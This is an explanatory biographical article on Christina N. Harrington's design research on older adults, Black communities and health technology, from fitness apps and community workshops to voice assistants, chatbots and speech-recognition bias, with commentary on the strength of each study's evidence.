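# Christina N. Harrington: design research on health, race and technology

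## Education, doctoral research and career

Christina N. Harrington is a designer and researcher who studies how older adults, Black communities and disabled people use technology, especially health technology. Her research is mostly qualitative, drawing on interviews, workshops and design sessions more than on large numerical datasets. She is a research scientist at Google in Atlanta and affiliate faculty at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, according to her biography in *Participatory AI & Social Justice* by Lupetti, Harrington and colleagues (2026), the outline of a panel at a Barcelona conference that April. She trained as an electrical engineer and then as an industrial designer, and taught at two universities before joining Google.

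Harrington works in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computing systems and how to design them. HCI overlaps with human factors, the study of how human abilities and limits should shape the design of products and systems. A human factors researcher might measure how large the type on a pill bottle has to be for a 75-year-old to read it. Universal design means designing a product so that people with a wide range of abilities can use it without adaptation. For example, a lever door handle works for someone who has arthritis or whose arms are full of groceries.

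In participatory design, the people whom a product affects help decide what it should be, often in joint working sessions called co-design. Health equity means that everyone has a fair chance to be healthy, whatever their race, income or disability. Harrington's early research was in human factors and universal design. She took up co-design at the end of her doctoral work, and race and income became central to her research only after the doctorate.

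### From engineering to design

Harrington earned a B.S. in electrical engineering at Virginia Tech and a master's degree in industrial design at North Carolina State University. In *Everything is by Design*, a 2023 episode of the Modern Figures Podcast, she began with an earlier experience, when her mother drove her three hours to take part in the National Society of Black Engineers (NSBE). A Tulane University biography from her years in Chicago described her as an engineer by trade who identifies as a designer.

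Harrington's portfolio from her master's program already focuses mainly on assistive devices and aging in place, which means growing old in one's own home instead of a care facility. She took her philosophy from the designer and educator Victor Papanek, who held that design matters only in how it relates to people. Her five-step process was to find the target group through fieldwork, look for existing problems and opportunities, assess needs, build prototypes, and refine the concept in field tests. Users supply observations and test results, but the designer seems to make most of the decisions. Harrington called this user-centered design, and much of the later change in her approach was a shift from it toward participatory design.

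She also worked in industry as a design researcher and UX (user experience) designer at companies such as Apple, Lenovo and Motorola. Women Talk Design's speaker profile, *Christina Harrington*, and the podcast's notes both list these employers without dates, so it is unclear when she held these jobs. According to Data & Society, a research institute that later gave her a fellowship, she also designed and evaluated household products for people with physical and sensory disabilities.

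### Exercise games and fitness apps

Harrington earned her doctorate at Georgia Tech, finishing in the fall of 2017 according to blackcomputeHER's *Christina Harrington*, a biography for a panel on being a Black woman in academia. The degree is listed as industrial design in that biography and as design in the 2026 one. Her research addressed inactivity among adults aged 65 and over, many of whom get less physical activity than recommended. Developers were offering them games and phone apps as a remedy.

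Harrington's earliest listed publication is about exergames, video games that people play by exercising. *Assessing Older Adults' Usability Challenges Using Kinect-Based Exergames* (Harrington, Hartley and colleagues, 2015) examined the difficulties older adults have with games that respond to a player's movements through the Kinect, a motion-sensing camera that Microsoft sold for its Xbox console. All four authors worked in Georgia Tech's Human Factors and Aging Laboratory. They wrote a second paper with L. H. Barg-Walkow, *Understanding older adults' perceptions of and attitudes towards exergames* (Barg-Walkow, Harrington and colleagues, 2017). Participants in that study had difficulties with the system but said they would use it in future and recommend it to people their age for improving health. The researchers concluded that older adults are open to exergames and that designers have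 to deal with the obstacles.

That is encouraging, but it is evidence only of intentions. It is easy for a participant to say that she would use a game again, and a game can help people's health only if they are still playing it months later.

Harrington studied the use of fitness technology over time in her dissertation, *Design for behavior change*, advised by Jon Sanford. Design for behavior change means shaping a product so that the people who use it do more of something, in this case exercise. Fitness apps are typically meant to do this by tracking people's activity and showing them the results in real time. People often use these apps irregularly or soon abandon them, which Harrington attributed to poor design and a lack of motivating features. Few researchers had looked closely at older adults, so she wanted to learn which motivational strategies would get them to exercise more and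 which ones they would accept.

She began with interviews about the psychology of physical activity, looking for motives that an app could act on, and derived six design strategies from them. Two of these, social influence and goal support, had already worked well in behavioral programs outside technology. In an app, social influence usually means involving other people, such as by sharing or comparing results, and goal support means helping the user set and track a target. Harrington then gave 39 older adults one mobile fitness app each, with different apps using different strategies, and followed them for ten weeks. She assessed their physical activity, use of the app and attitudes to health and fitness apps in general.

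Participants' physical activity trended above baseline with social influence, but they accepted this strategy less than others and preferred goal support. They also asked for a single place to track sleep, hydration and pain management along with activity.

The activity result is fairly weak evidence. Researchers tend to use the word "trend" when a difference is in the expected direction but not firm. Thirty-nine people is also a small number to divide among several apps; if all six strategies had a separate group, each group had six or seven members. People who join a fitness study may also walk more for a while regardless of the app they use. The finding about acceptance seems stronger, since it is based on what participants told Harrington after weeks of using an app, not on a small difference in movement.

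The strategy with the promising activity trend was one that people liked less, which is a problem for a designer because people soon stop using an app they dislike. Harrington wrote that participants objected to social influence "in its current implementation", so they may have disliked one app's particular social features rather than the idea of exercising in company. The study could not easily separate these explanations, because each participant encountered a strategy inside a whole app with its own screens, menus and irritations. Harrington responded with criteria and guidelines that combined motivation with universal and inclusive design, and finished by designing a possible health-tracking app based on them.

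Harrington was also working on accessibility at the time. *Universally Accessible mHealth Apps for Older Adults* (Harrington, Ruzic and Sanford, 2017) treated universal access as a way to increase adoption of mobile health ("mHealth") apps and prolong their use. This work relates to her dissertation because a well-chosen goal doesn't help a person who cannot read the screen it appears on. Her CSAuthors bibliography, *Christina N. Harrington*, also lists a 2016 paper on GatePal, a universal design for helping departing air travelers find their way and stay informed.

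After the ten-week fitness-app trial, Harrington, Wilcox and colleagues held seven co-design sessions with 25 of the older adults who had taken part, described in *Designing Health and Fitness Apps with Older Adults* (2018). They called the method experience-based co-design. Each session had three or four people on average, and those who had kept using their assigned app met separately from those who had not. The people who had continued gave more detailed feedback, and the researchers concluded that long-term use of a sample technology is an important prerequisite for devising useful features for a new one.

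The practical advice is sensible. Someone who has carried a step counter for ten weeks knows that it misses the stairs or that the reminder comes during lunch, while someone who first saw it that morning can only guess. But "prerequisite" is too strong a word for what the comparison shows. The participants chose for themselves whether to keep using the app, and those who did may have been more at ease with technology from the start, which would have given them more to offer in any design session. The people who gave up also have valuable knowledge, because they know what made them stop. A designer who followed the advice too literally would recruit people whom the existing products already suit, and would hear least from the people those products had failed.

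### Northwestern, DePaul and Carnegie Mellon

After Georgia Tech, Harrington became a postdoctoral fellow in the Inclusive Technology Lab at Northwestern University. Her dissertation had treated people over 65 more or less as one population, but her focus soon shifted. At the same May 2018 conference as the fitness-app paper, she also published one on co-creation with low-income African American older adults. According to *Christina Harrington*, the Encore.org profile that accompanied her next fellowship, she believes that identity frames how people understand, use and accept technology, and that older adults are not a monolith. On this view, a fitness app may fail with different older adults for quite different reasons, which would be lost in a study that averages over them.

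She also changed her method, turning to community-based participatory research, in which a community and outside researchers work as partners on a problem that matters to the community. In Chicago, she held design workshops with Black elders in and around Washington Park, one of the most medically underserved areas in the United States. Her local partners included the Renaissance Collaborative Senior Village and the Southside Healthy Aging Resource Experts Network.

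She then became an assistant professor at DePaul University, also in Chicago, where she taught human-computer interaction, interaction design and ethics in technology design. Her starting date is uncertain. RECOGNIZE's *Christina Harrington*, the author biography beside a design essay dated September 30, 2019, still lists her at Northwestern. If the biography was current when the essay came out, she started at DePaul in the fall of 2019 at the earliest. Encore.org lists the Northwestern fellowship and the DePaul professorship together, so the two posts may have overlapped, or the profile may mix older and newer text.

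Harrington had left DePaul by September 13, 2021, when Revision Path's *Dr. Christina N. Harrington* (2021) came out, and was an assistant professor in Carnegie Mellon's Human-Computer Interaction Institute. The podcast's host asked how her earlier teaching had prepared her for the opportunity, which suggests that the job was new. She probably moved in 2021, though none of her biographies gives the month. She also held a courtesy appointment, a secondary affiliation, in Carnegie Mellon's School of Design. Of the 39 publications that CSAuthors lists for her between 2015 and 2025, 19 date from 2021 to 2023, including her studies of voice assistants and chatbots for health questions.

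Harrington directed the Equity and Health Innovations Design Research Lab while she was at DePaul and later directed a lab with the same name at Carnegie Mellon, so it evidently moved with her. Next Avenue, an online publication for older readers, described the lab's purpose as envisioning health and racial equity for marginalized communities through design. In the announcement of a Georgia Tech seminar talk from her Carnegie Mellon years, *IC Spring Seminar Series with Guest Speaker Christina Harrington*, she drew on community-based participatory design and on design justice, an approach that gives the lead to people whom designers have usually overlooked. She argued that research rooted in communities can break down the habit of treating marginalized groups as "other", and called for researchers to consider race, age and cultural background together.

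### Honors and the move to Google

Her best-known career honor is the 2022 Skip Ellis Early Career Award, from the Computing Research Association's committee on widening participation. The award is named after Clarence "Skip" Ellis, the first African American to earn a doctorate in computer science and the first to become a Fellow of the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society (CRA, 2022). Each year the committee gives it to one person from a group underrepresented in computing, such as Black, Hispanic and Indigenous researchers and people with disabilities. Winners must have made significant research contributions and served the profession, especially through outreach to underrepresented groups.

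As a faculty fellow at Data & Society in 2022–23, Harrington planned to examine how older African Americans experience and value voice technologies, where speech recognition treats speakers unequally, and how far researchers include marginalized voices in their work on it. While at DePaul, she held the Encore Public Voices Fellowship from Encore.org (now CoGenerate). The fellowship supports people from diverse backgrounds who speak publicly about aging, longevity and relations between generations. Harrington wanted to use it to tell stories of what she called "the forgotten middle", people who may face ageism, racism and classism in the technology they use and elsewhere in their lives.

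Harrington has held two different roles at Google. Her Data & Society biography describes her as an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon and a visiting faculty researcher at Google, so the university was her main post at the time. By April 2026 she was a research scientist at Google, with a Google address, and Carnegie Mellon was her secondary affiliation. The change came sometime between then and April 2023, when Modern Figures Podcast introduced her as an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon and director of the lab. Her 2026 biography doesn't mention the lab.

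Harrington's Google Research profile lists work on public participation in the design of health AI and on how image generators depict disabled people. It also retains a line from her university biographies about the barriers that corporate approaches to design have created. Other pages have not been updated since her move to Google. Stanford HAI's profile, for example, still lists her as an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon and director of the lab.

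## Design workshops with Black communities

Harrington developed her approach to community workshops in Chicago, first at Northwestern, where her main collaborator was Anne Marie Piper, and then at DePaul. In *Informing Design through Sociocultural Values*, Harrington and Piper (2018) treated co-creation with low-income African American older adults as a way to bring people's social and cultural values into a design. In *How to Design for the Margins*, Tran (2020) described Harrington's position as designing with users and not just for them. Much of Harrington's writing from these years is about why this proved hard to do.

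### Health workshops at a senior center

In *Engaging Low-Income African American Older Adults in Health Discussions*, Harrington, Borgos-Rodriguez and Piper (2019) wanted to learn how participants experienced their own health and whether a design workshop was a good place to discuss it. Six months later, in *Deconstructing Community-Based Collaborative Design*, Harrington, Erete and Piper (2019) re-examined the same workshops, this time considering their own assumptions as well as what residents had said.

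Before the study began, team members spent several months volunteering at a residential senior center in a predominantly Black neighborhood, where they handed out food and went to community meetings. They planned the workshops with the center's Resident Service Coordinator. Thirteen residents aged 65 to 79 enrolled, ten of them women, and the team paid them for each workshop. All had incomes below $20,000 a year, and only seven reported going online once a month.

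The group met five times in five weeks, for about two hours each time. Residents made collages about health and then used Photovoice, a research method in which people photograph their surroundings and discuss the pictures. They turned the problems they found into questions beginning "How might we", brainstormed answers, and made rough paper models of their ideas. The researchers changed the activities from week to week in response to residents' comments, and interviewed the residents at the end.

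The residents wanted cleaner and safer neighborhoods, better-maintained housing, easier access to fresh food and medical supplies, and a better way to communicate with medical staff. Their mock-ups included a petition to housing authority committees. A designer who assumed that older adults need a health app would probably have missed most of these concerns, because tools like step counters don't address housing problems such as mold in the carpet.

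*Engaging Low-Income African American Older Adults in Health Discussions* groups its findings under three headings: people's comfort with discussing community versus personal health, the influence of the social and cultural setting on how they took part, and empowerment among people with unequal opportunities. Harrington and her coauthors thought that workshops like these could be a means of activism. Residents expressed a sense of ownership over their health decisions and their ability to change things locally, but they did so at the end of a series they had helped to shape, to researchers they had come to know. The petition's outcome would be better evidence, but the researchers do not report one.

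### The case against the standard workshop

Sheena Erete, the second author of the 2019 critique, was at DePaul and had run her own workshops. Harrington and colleagues argued that participatory design is meant to share power with participants, but that the usual workshop reflects the habits of designers who are white, young and at least middle class. They objected to brainstorming without constraints, activities that participants find childish or obscure, pressing people for personal stories, and favoring new technology over resources a neighborhood already has. They also criticized researchers who leave once they have their data.

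Brainstorming at the senior center is a good example. Designers usually begin with an open question, such as "How might we make it easier to get fresh food?" In what is called "blue-sky" thinking, they ask everyone for as many ideas as possible and put off criticism, so that nobody drops a promising idea too early over worries about cost. Participants then sketch the ideas and build models of a few.

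To make residents comfortable, Harrington's team chose activities similar to the center's own recreation, such as arts and crafts, that required no knowledge of a particular technology or design technique. Residents responded well to the collages, partly because the researchers brought local magazines and advertisements. But many felt belittled when the team later handed out markers, colored pencils and sketching paper for the brainstorming. One resident compared it to coloring in elementary school and told the researchers, "It might make sense to you but it don't make sense to us."

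Residents also found it difficult or impossible to set practical limits aside. They were short of money and services, and ideas that ignored this seemed unhelpful. The petition suited them better because they could pursue it themselves, without relying on researchers or local government.

People may enjoy using a material in a craft class but resent being asked to use it to discuss their housing. The team had planned the activities with the center's staff, but staff may be no better than researchers at predicting how residents will react to an exercise. By 2022 Harrington was describing a more flexible approach, in which people could write, sketch, build or talk into a voice recorder.

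Erete's workshops were about civic technology, the digital systems that cities use to collect data and provide services. They drew 14 people in one underserved Chicago neighborhood and 41 in another. Each lasted about three hours and included an exercise in which groups marked their neighborhood's strengths, problems and technology gaps on a large map. At one table, a Black small-business owner asked what mapping was, which seemed to surprise a white teacher there, and people joked about the colored sticky notes. Other participants grew bored or resisted inventing technical solutions because they were "not techie".

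The distrust extended beyond the materials to universities and their researchers. Several residents of the senior center remembered racial discrimination by Northwestern, the researchers' university. They said it had used Black people in studies while denying them equal treatment at its hospital. One also mentioned the Tuskegee study, in which researchers deceived Black men into believing they were receiving treatment for syphilis. Others had taken part in projects at local universities and never heard from the researchers again. Some residents agreed to participate to support Harrington as a young Black woman in higher education, but they doubted that academics of any race understood daily life in their neighborhood.

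Sharing personal stories was more immediately risky because the workshops took place where the participants lived. Residents worried that if they complained too much about mold or poor facilities, the management might not renew their leases. Some were unwilling to mention past drug use. This reluctance probably helps explain why community health was easier to discuss. In the audio recordings of Erete's workshops, participants told each other more in private than they would tell the group at their table.

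Harrington and colleagues recommended that researchers learn a community's history with their institution before they start, and stay involved after the study ends. In their view, researchers should let people tell the stories they choose, accept that some details will be missing, and judge a solution by the community's standards, even if it involves no new technology. They also recommended looking for ways to pay residents as one would pay co-designers. Because many funders of HCI favor computing and engineering, Harrington and colleagues suggested seeking money from foundations concerned with social justice.

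The advice about history and disclosure has good support, because participants themselves named the university and the landlord as reasons for caution. The broader claim that the workshop is a white, middle-class form is harder to accept, because neither series had a comparison group of affluent white participants, who might also have been insulted by being given crayons. Erete's participants also complicate the claim about class. Of the 37 who completed a survey, 34 had some college education, and the average household income among those who reported it was between $60,000 and $69,000. Unfamiliar design conventions may put off anyone who hasn't been to design school, which would be a reason to change them regardless of participants' race or class.

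### Speculative design and Afrofuturism

Harrington's next studies asked people to imagine more freely, which may seem to contradict the critique's recommendations. Speculative design means making imagined future objects or scenarios to discuss which futures people want. For instance, a designer might make a convincing advertisement for a memory-recording implant so that people can argue about it before anyone builds one. A design fiction is a story about such an invention and the world around it.

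Harrington and Dillahunt (2021), in *Eliciting Tech Futures Among Black Young Adults*, noted that speculative design had developed largely in universities in wealthy countries and tended to leave out racism and poverty. They turned to Afrofuturism, the art and thought that imagines futures centered on Black people and their histories. Afrofuturist novelists include Octavia Butler and N. K. Jemisin. Woodrow Winchester had already urged HCI researchers to use Afrofuturism to put Black voices at the center of a design.

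Afrofuturism partly answers the objection to blue-sky thinking, because participants start from oppression and consider what would have to change, whereas in ordinary brainstorming they set their constraints aside. But the residents of the senior center had also complained that imagining things didn't get anything fixed, and making the exercise more relevant doesn't solve that problem.

### Imagined futures in the summer of 2020

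Harrington and Tawanna Dillahunt, of the University of Michigan, worked with the Arts Incubator, which the artist Theaster Gates established in Chicago's Washington Park neighborhood. Its Design Apprenticeship Program pays people aged 14 to 24 to learn design and use it on neighborhood projects. The researchers began planning with its staff in the fall of 2019, then moved the study online because of COVID-19.

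Six apprentices joined, five of them young Black women. The researchers call them young adults, but their average age was 17.6 and three were still in high school. Five had full-time jobs. They met on Zoom for six sessions of about two hours each and were paid their apprenticeship rate. During the sessions they worked in a paper design workbook that the researchers had mailed them.

In the first session Harrington and Dillahunt introduced speculative design and Afrofuturism and showed clips from *Black Mirror*, a television series about the terrible consequences of technology. The students then listed what would make Chicago a utopia or a dystopia. In the next two sessions they learned about technologies such as facial recognition and self-driving vehicles, described a utopia for themselves and for their neighborhood, and began to draw storyboards. They spent the fourth and fifth sessions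 writing design fictions and working their ideas into one another's stories. The last session was for deciding how to present the results to the public. The researchers looked for recurring themes in the transcripts, storyboards and stories.

The students quickly connected the clips with things they knew. One episode shows a society in which everyone rates everyone else, and a student called Erica (the names are pseudonyms) compared it to the way a criminal record holds people back after prison. Another features an implant that replays memories. Kendall expected "they" would use the recordings against communities like hers, and others suggested "they" might be the police, teachers or other authorities.

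Their own inventions were more hopeful. Erica and Ashley imagined magnetic rings in 2050 that could clean the ocean or feed homeless people when the wearer put them together and stated an intention. In Ayanna's story, set in 2035, a doctor builds magnets into the sidewalks of a small town to pull a deadly virus out of people's bodies. Neighboring towns laugh at her and refuse to copy the idea, so only hers becomes a utopia. Brandon wrote about eyewear that lets people eat dinner with friends in virtual restaurants after COVID has made social distancing permanent. The wearers find that their words can change the world, and eventually no longer need the device.

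Harrington and Dillahunt concluded that the students had trouble imagining a future without today's social problems, and that all the technological futures they imagined contained some form of racism. They asked how anyone who had never lived in a world without racism could imagine technology in one. To explain this, they drew on Antonio Gramsci's idea of cultural hegemony, in which dominant groups control a society's culture and therefore what other people can imagine. They also observed that much of what the students called utopia, such as fair access to housing, is already ordinary life for other groups.

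That observation is persuasive, but the claim about the limits of imagination goes further than the stories support. As the paper retells them, the three inventions deal with pollution, hunger, disease and isolation, and racism is not an explicit theme in any of them. In discussion, Brandon readily described a Chicago that had no police because nobody needed them. A story about a useful invention also tends to need a problem for the invention to solve. The students were writing during a pandemic and a summer of protests against police violence, after an introduction based on *Black Mirror*, and young people from a wealthy suburb might also have written about viruses in those circumstances.

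Working remotely had mixed results. The students liked the workbook, which gave them time to think before speaking. Paper and pens had insulted many of the older residents, but the same materials worked well with these students, who were design apprentices and had signed up partly to learn to invent things. The students disliked Zoom, and the researchers had to reschedule two sessions because students didn't show up. The researchers also dropped a planned social media campaign because the students felt their ideas were too rough or personal to share.

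### Afrofuturist tools and the "Freedom Dreams" lecture

In *Speculative Blackness* (2021), Kirsten Bray and Harrington considered how Afrofuturism could help designers make more inclusive probes, which are workshop objects or exercises that prompt people to respond. Such probes might replace materials like the *Black Mirror* clips, which came from a series that wasn't made with Black futures in mind.

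The "Radical Futures" work extended this approach with a toolkit, the Building Utopia deck (2022), that made it easier for others to use. Researchers and a Detroit non-profit later adapted a workbook version for five weeks of remote workshops on alternative economic models. The method was then in use beyond Chicago, though still among a fairly small circle of researchers and community organizations. *"All that You Touch, You Change"* (2022) called for expanding the canon of speculative design, the works that designers treat as models, toward Black futuring. Its title is a line from Butler's novel *Parable of the Sower*.

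In *Freedom Dreams*, a lecture for a series on race and technology during her time at Carnegie Mellon, Harrington described the broader purpose of this work. She took the title from Robin D. G. Kelley's history of the Black radical imagination, which describes movements that questioned what society considers normal and envisioned other ways to live. Her aim was "not only imagining different futures but dismantling the concepts of 'otherness'" that often accompany attempts to imagine the future with marginalized groups. Designers would then focus on Black, older and disabled people from the start, instead of treating them as special cases and making adjustments for them later.

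### Small groups, heavy demands and few products

The three Chicago studies involved 13, 55 and 6 people, and local organizations helped find them. Residents of a center that sponsors wellness activities may differ from older adults who live alone, and paid design apprentices are not typical teenagers. Harrington and Dillahunt described their study as an exploratory case study and cited earlier work that drew rich material from a small group. Such numbers are common in this kind of research. For example, Reinecke, Rosner, Ogbonnaya-Ogburu and colleagues held two design-fiction workshops about AI with 10 Black Americans.

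This argument defends some findings well and others poorly. A few offended residents are enough to warn a designer that colored pencils can cause offense, but thirteen people cannot show how common the reaction is, or whether it has more to do with age, race or income. The claim that racism limits what young people can imagine is causal, and would need a comparison between groups to support it.

The workshops also took up time that participants could barely spare. One apprentice, who was uncomfortable meeting online and preferred to work at a main job, left after the third session. Brandon was looking after siblings during the sessions. Harrington and Dillahunt recommended shorter online meetings, with time between them for independent work. Harrington and colleagues had already argued for better compensation, but money doesn't protect a tenant who has criticized the landlord. They also proposed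 a long relationship with the community, which shifts some of the burden to researchers. Participants asked Erete for campus tours, talks at a church and help at an understaffed food pantry. Universities give little credit for such work, and the paper warned that researchers will keep abandoning communities unless academic culture changes.

None of the three studies produced a working technology. Harrington and colleagues argued that a deep understanding of people's lives is a contribution in itself, and that a community may have better uses for a workshop than designing a new device. They also proposed that researchers ask what can be done immediately after a workshop so that residents notice a difference. By that standard, Erete's workshops did better than those at the senior center. Erete put interested residents in touch with city officials and used the findings to argue for an annual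 grant for small community-led non-profits, which was later created. The older adults at the senior center received a one-page summary with a list of health resources, and the lead researcher began discussing future research topics with them.

The apprentices' questions about who could use a technology, what it would cost and whether it would do more harm than good are easier to apply than their inventions, which were never meant as product plans. A company developing a memory recorder could address Kendall's objection by deciding who may demand the recordings before deciding how to store them, though the apprentices had no way to make a company do this.

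## Voice assistants and chatbots for health questions

In the Chicago workshops, Harrington asked residents what they wanted to change about their health and their neighborhoods. Her next health studies examined two technologies that companies were already promoting, voice assistants, which respond aloud to spoken requests, and chatbots, which usually respond to typed ones. Speech seems to suit older adults because it doesn't require typing or reading small print. Someone with a new prescription could ask about side effects at home, without waiting for an appointment.

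### First encounters with a smart speaker

For *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*, Harrington, Garg and colleagues (2022) recruited 34 Black older adults from lower-income neighborhoods in Chicago and Detroit and analyzed data from the 30 who stayed in the study. They were 60 to 84 years old, and 25 were women. More than half had never used a stand-alone voice assistant. Seventeen had a bachelor's or master's degree, and the researchers acknowledged the group's high level of education as a possible limitation.

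Harrington and Woodward (2021) explained in *I Wouldn't Search That With My Mobile Phone* that one aim of the study was to learn whether conversational devices seemed more helpful than ordinary web searches. The study ran from March 2020 to January 2021, and 19 participants joined over Zoom because of the pandemic. For five days, they kept a paper diary of health questions they would put to various websites and voice assistants. They then discussed the diaries in interviews and chose which resource they would use for sample questions.

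Finally, each participant met a researcher one-on-one to try a Google Home, Google's smart speaker. After a few practice commands, they asked it about a new medication, the symptoms of high blood pressure, changing their diet because of diabetes, and any other health topic they liked. They used the speaker only in these sessions, so the study cannot show whether they would have improved with practice or stopped using it.

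Participants made 12 or 13 queries each on average. Of the 200 health questions Harrington and colleagues counted, 39 were about managing an existing illness and 39 about the doses, interactions or side effects of medicines. Some participants wanted answers for someone like themselves. One wanted to know which numbers a 62-year-old African American woman with obesity and prediabetes should aim for. The smart speaker often failed to answer questions that mentioned race.

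The smart speaker responded only after "Hey Google" or "Okay Google", and all but two participants had trouble with this. One said only "Google" before 13 of 14 queries, and others tried "Hi Google", as they might greet a person. The device also started responding before people had finished. One woman said she was borderline diabetic and asked for information on preventing diabetes, but the device responded after the word "information" with general facts about glucose intolerance.

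### One question about blood pressure pills

Sometimes the speaker couldn't answer even when it received the whole question. Participant P06, a 71-year-old retired man with a master's degree, had used voice assistants occasionally. He told the speaker that he took several medicines for high blood pressure but couldn't think of the name, and asked for some names. The speaker said it didn't know how to help.

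That response didn't indicate what was wrong with the question, so P06 had to guess. He tried a single direct instruction: "I want you to tell me the blood pressure medications on the market." This time the speaker listed eight medicines from the website Healthline.

P06's second attempt worked, but he had removed everything about himself from it. His first version sounds as if he had forgotten the name of a pill he already takes, a familiar problem at the pharmacy counter. He got a list of products that might not include his own. The researchers understood him to be asking which types were available. If they were right, he lost less by rewording the question, though he still had to ask twice.

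One participant said she would have to write her questions down beforehand and couldn't ask on the spur of the moment. Another wanted the answer immediately and said that having to work out how to ask was "defeating my purpose". Many blamed their own technical skills. Some gave up on a question and asked about something else, which could be dangerous if the abandoned question was about taking two medicines together.

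### Code-switching for a machine

Code-switching here means changing one's dialect or manner of speech to suit the listener, though linguists first used the term for alternating between languages. Many Black Americans do it at work or elsewhere that people may judge them for how they talk. They may switch out of African American English, a dialect with consistent rules of grammar and pronunciation. For example, "my pressure be high in the morning" means that the speaker's blood pressure is usually high then. A system that treats "be" as a mistake for "is" loses the information that this is usual, which a doctor would want to know.

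Participants in the Google Home study said they had to choose different words, avoid forms such as "gonna" and "fixin", and put less inflection in their voices. One compared this to the code-switching that she and others do "all the time", depending on whom they are talking to. Some assumed that the device required standard English and adjusted their speech before trying anything else.

Harrington and colleagues concluded that cultural background explained many of the breakdowns better than age or unfamiliarity with technology. Their evidence is fairly weak. They had no comparison group, and earlier researchers had found that other older adults also struggle with wake-up phrases. Participant P06's first question was ordinary conversational English, and the researchers classed his solution as rewording, not a change of dialect. Sound quality may also have caused some problems for the 19 people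 on Zoom.

The device's records probably understate the role of dialect. If people switch to standard English before they speak, the log contains no failures to recognize African American English. A better test would have the same people ask the same questions in both dialects. But even if the device had understood their everyday speech perfectly, participants who expected otherwise would still have made the effort to switch.

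A later experiment measured part of this adjustment. According to Newswise's *Machine Listening Making Speech Recognition Systems More Inclusive*, 19 Black adults who had experienced problems with voice technology asked questions as if to someone they knew, to a stranger and to a voice assistant. They spoke more slowly to the assistant and varied their pitch less, which matches what Harrington's participants had described. White speakers may also slow down for a machine, so the result is better evidence that people adjust their speech than of why they do. Courtney Heldreth, a Google researcher who has also worked with Harrington, co-authored the study.

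### How well speech recognition works now

Researchers usually judge speech recognition by its word error rate, the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a share of the words spoken. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial systems had roughly twice the error rate for Black speakers as for white speakers. In *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues (2025) reviewed 44 papers on automatic speech recognition (ASR) and related technology but ran no new tests. They described higher error rates for speakers of African American English as a consistent finding, and attributed the gap partly to too little African American English in training recordings and partly to transcribers who don't know the dialect.

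In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine speech recognition models that anyone can download. All nine had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any other ethnic group. The most accurate model for Black speakers, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, got about 8.5% of their words wrong, compared with 2.8% for white speakers. The gap between Black and white speakers was statistically significant for every model except OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3.

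These results are good by older standards, but one misheard word in 12 is still a lot when that word may be the name of a medicine, or "fifty" heard as "fifteen". All the speakers in this test read the same scripted sentences, which isolates pronunciation and recording conditions but leaves out the grammar and vocabulary of African American English. The models may do worse on spontaneous questions.

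In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found that the gap between mainstream US English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking across 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025. It narrowed significantly over time in only two of their eight datasets. Most of the accents belonged to people who spoke English as a second language, so this is indirect evidence about Black Americans.

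Their explanation would apply to African American English as well. Developers test each new system on standard sets of recordings, and only 12 of the 61 such tests that Metzger and colleagues examined considered accent diversity at all. A developer who always tests mainstream English will notice if a new version handles it worse, but may miss a decline for speakers of other varieties.

One remedy is to collect better recordings. Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (2025) reports that Heldreth and Gloria Washington, a Howard University professor, came up with Project Elevate Black Voices, a partnership between Howard and Google to add more Black speech to the data that developers use. This addresses the shortage of data more directly than asking speakers to change how they talk. Collecting one kind of Black speech won't be enough because, as Cunningham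 and colleagues point out, the dialect varies by region, generation and gender.

Of the complaints from 2022, unequal speech recognition is still a problem, at least in the downloadable models. Having to word a question exactly right is probably much less of one, because chatbots now run on large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can handle rambling requests. A current chatbot would have little trouble with P06's first question if it recognized his words correctly.

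### Chatbots with different faces

People may not trust a voice assistant's answer even when it recognizes their speech accurately. In *Trust, Comfort and Relatability*, Harrington and Egede (2023) studied how Black older adults perceived health chatbots whose characters differed in race, age and gender. Participants thought chatbots could be useful for finding health information, and the character's apparent identity affected how trustworthy and credible they found the chatbot.

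According to the summary in *Promise or Peril?* (Parker, Vardoulakis and Harrington, 2026), Black chatbots were more relatable, but changing the character's race did little to overcome Black people's long-standing distrust of the healthcare system and health technology.

This makes sense, because the character and the institution behind it raise different questions. A picture of a Black nurse may make it easier to start a conversation about diabetes, but users can't learn from it where the advice comes from, whether their insurer can read the conversation, or who is responsible if the advice is wrong. A new avatar also wouldn't address the complaints of the Chicago residents who remembered discrimination at a university hospital. Some users might even find the friendly face manipulative if nothing else changed.

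*Leveraging human-centered design and causal pathway diagramming* describes focus groups on a chatbot for breast cancer screening. The designers had named the chatbot "Sesi", which means "sister" in Sotho, a southern African language. Participants wanted a culturally inclusive design but felt that this one conflated African and Black American experience, and they questioned its credibility and intentions. They also doubted that an app they might use once a year was worth downloading, but said they would use it if it let them schedule a mammogram more efficiently than by phone.

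The Sesi prototype is only one example, and its clumsy name doesn't show that every culturally specific design will fail. Letting users choose a character for themselves might avoid some of these mistakes. But when older adults customized a voice assistant's age, gender and race in *No Not That Voice Again*, their choices brought out stereotypes about all three.

Other research suggests changes to more than appearance. In *Testing 3 Modalities (Voice Assistant, Chatbot, and Mobile App)*, Bosco, Shojaei and colleagues had 15 older Black adults look for information about Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. Participants wanted to know the source of the information and how to contact doctors and organizations. They also wanted to be able to slow the conversation down or have the system repeat something.

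Participants considered the researchers' voice assistant and chatbot safer and less intrusive than Siri or Alexa, possibly because they knew these were not commercial products. If so, who runs a system may matter more than what it looks like. The study used the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person does some of the system's work, so the conversations may have gone more smoothly than they would with a real product.

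### What a fair system would be

For *Envisioning Equitable Speech Technologies for Black Older Adults* (2023), Robin Brewer, Harrington and Heldreth held design workshops and interviews with 16 people to learn what Black older adults want from speech technology. Participants imagined voice technology that understood cultural context better and reduced cultural dissonance, the feeling that a product doesn't fit one's culture. Their ideas did not share a single goal, and the researchers found tensions between making a system fair, making it inclusive and making it representative.

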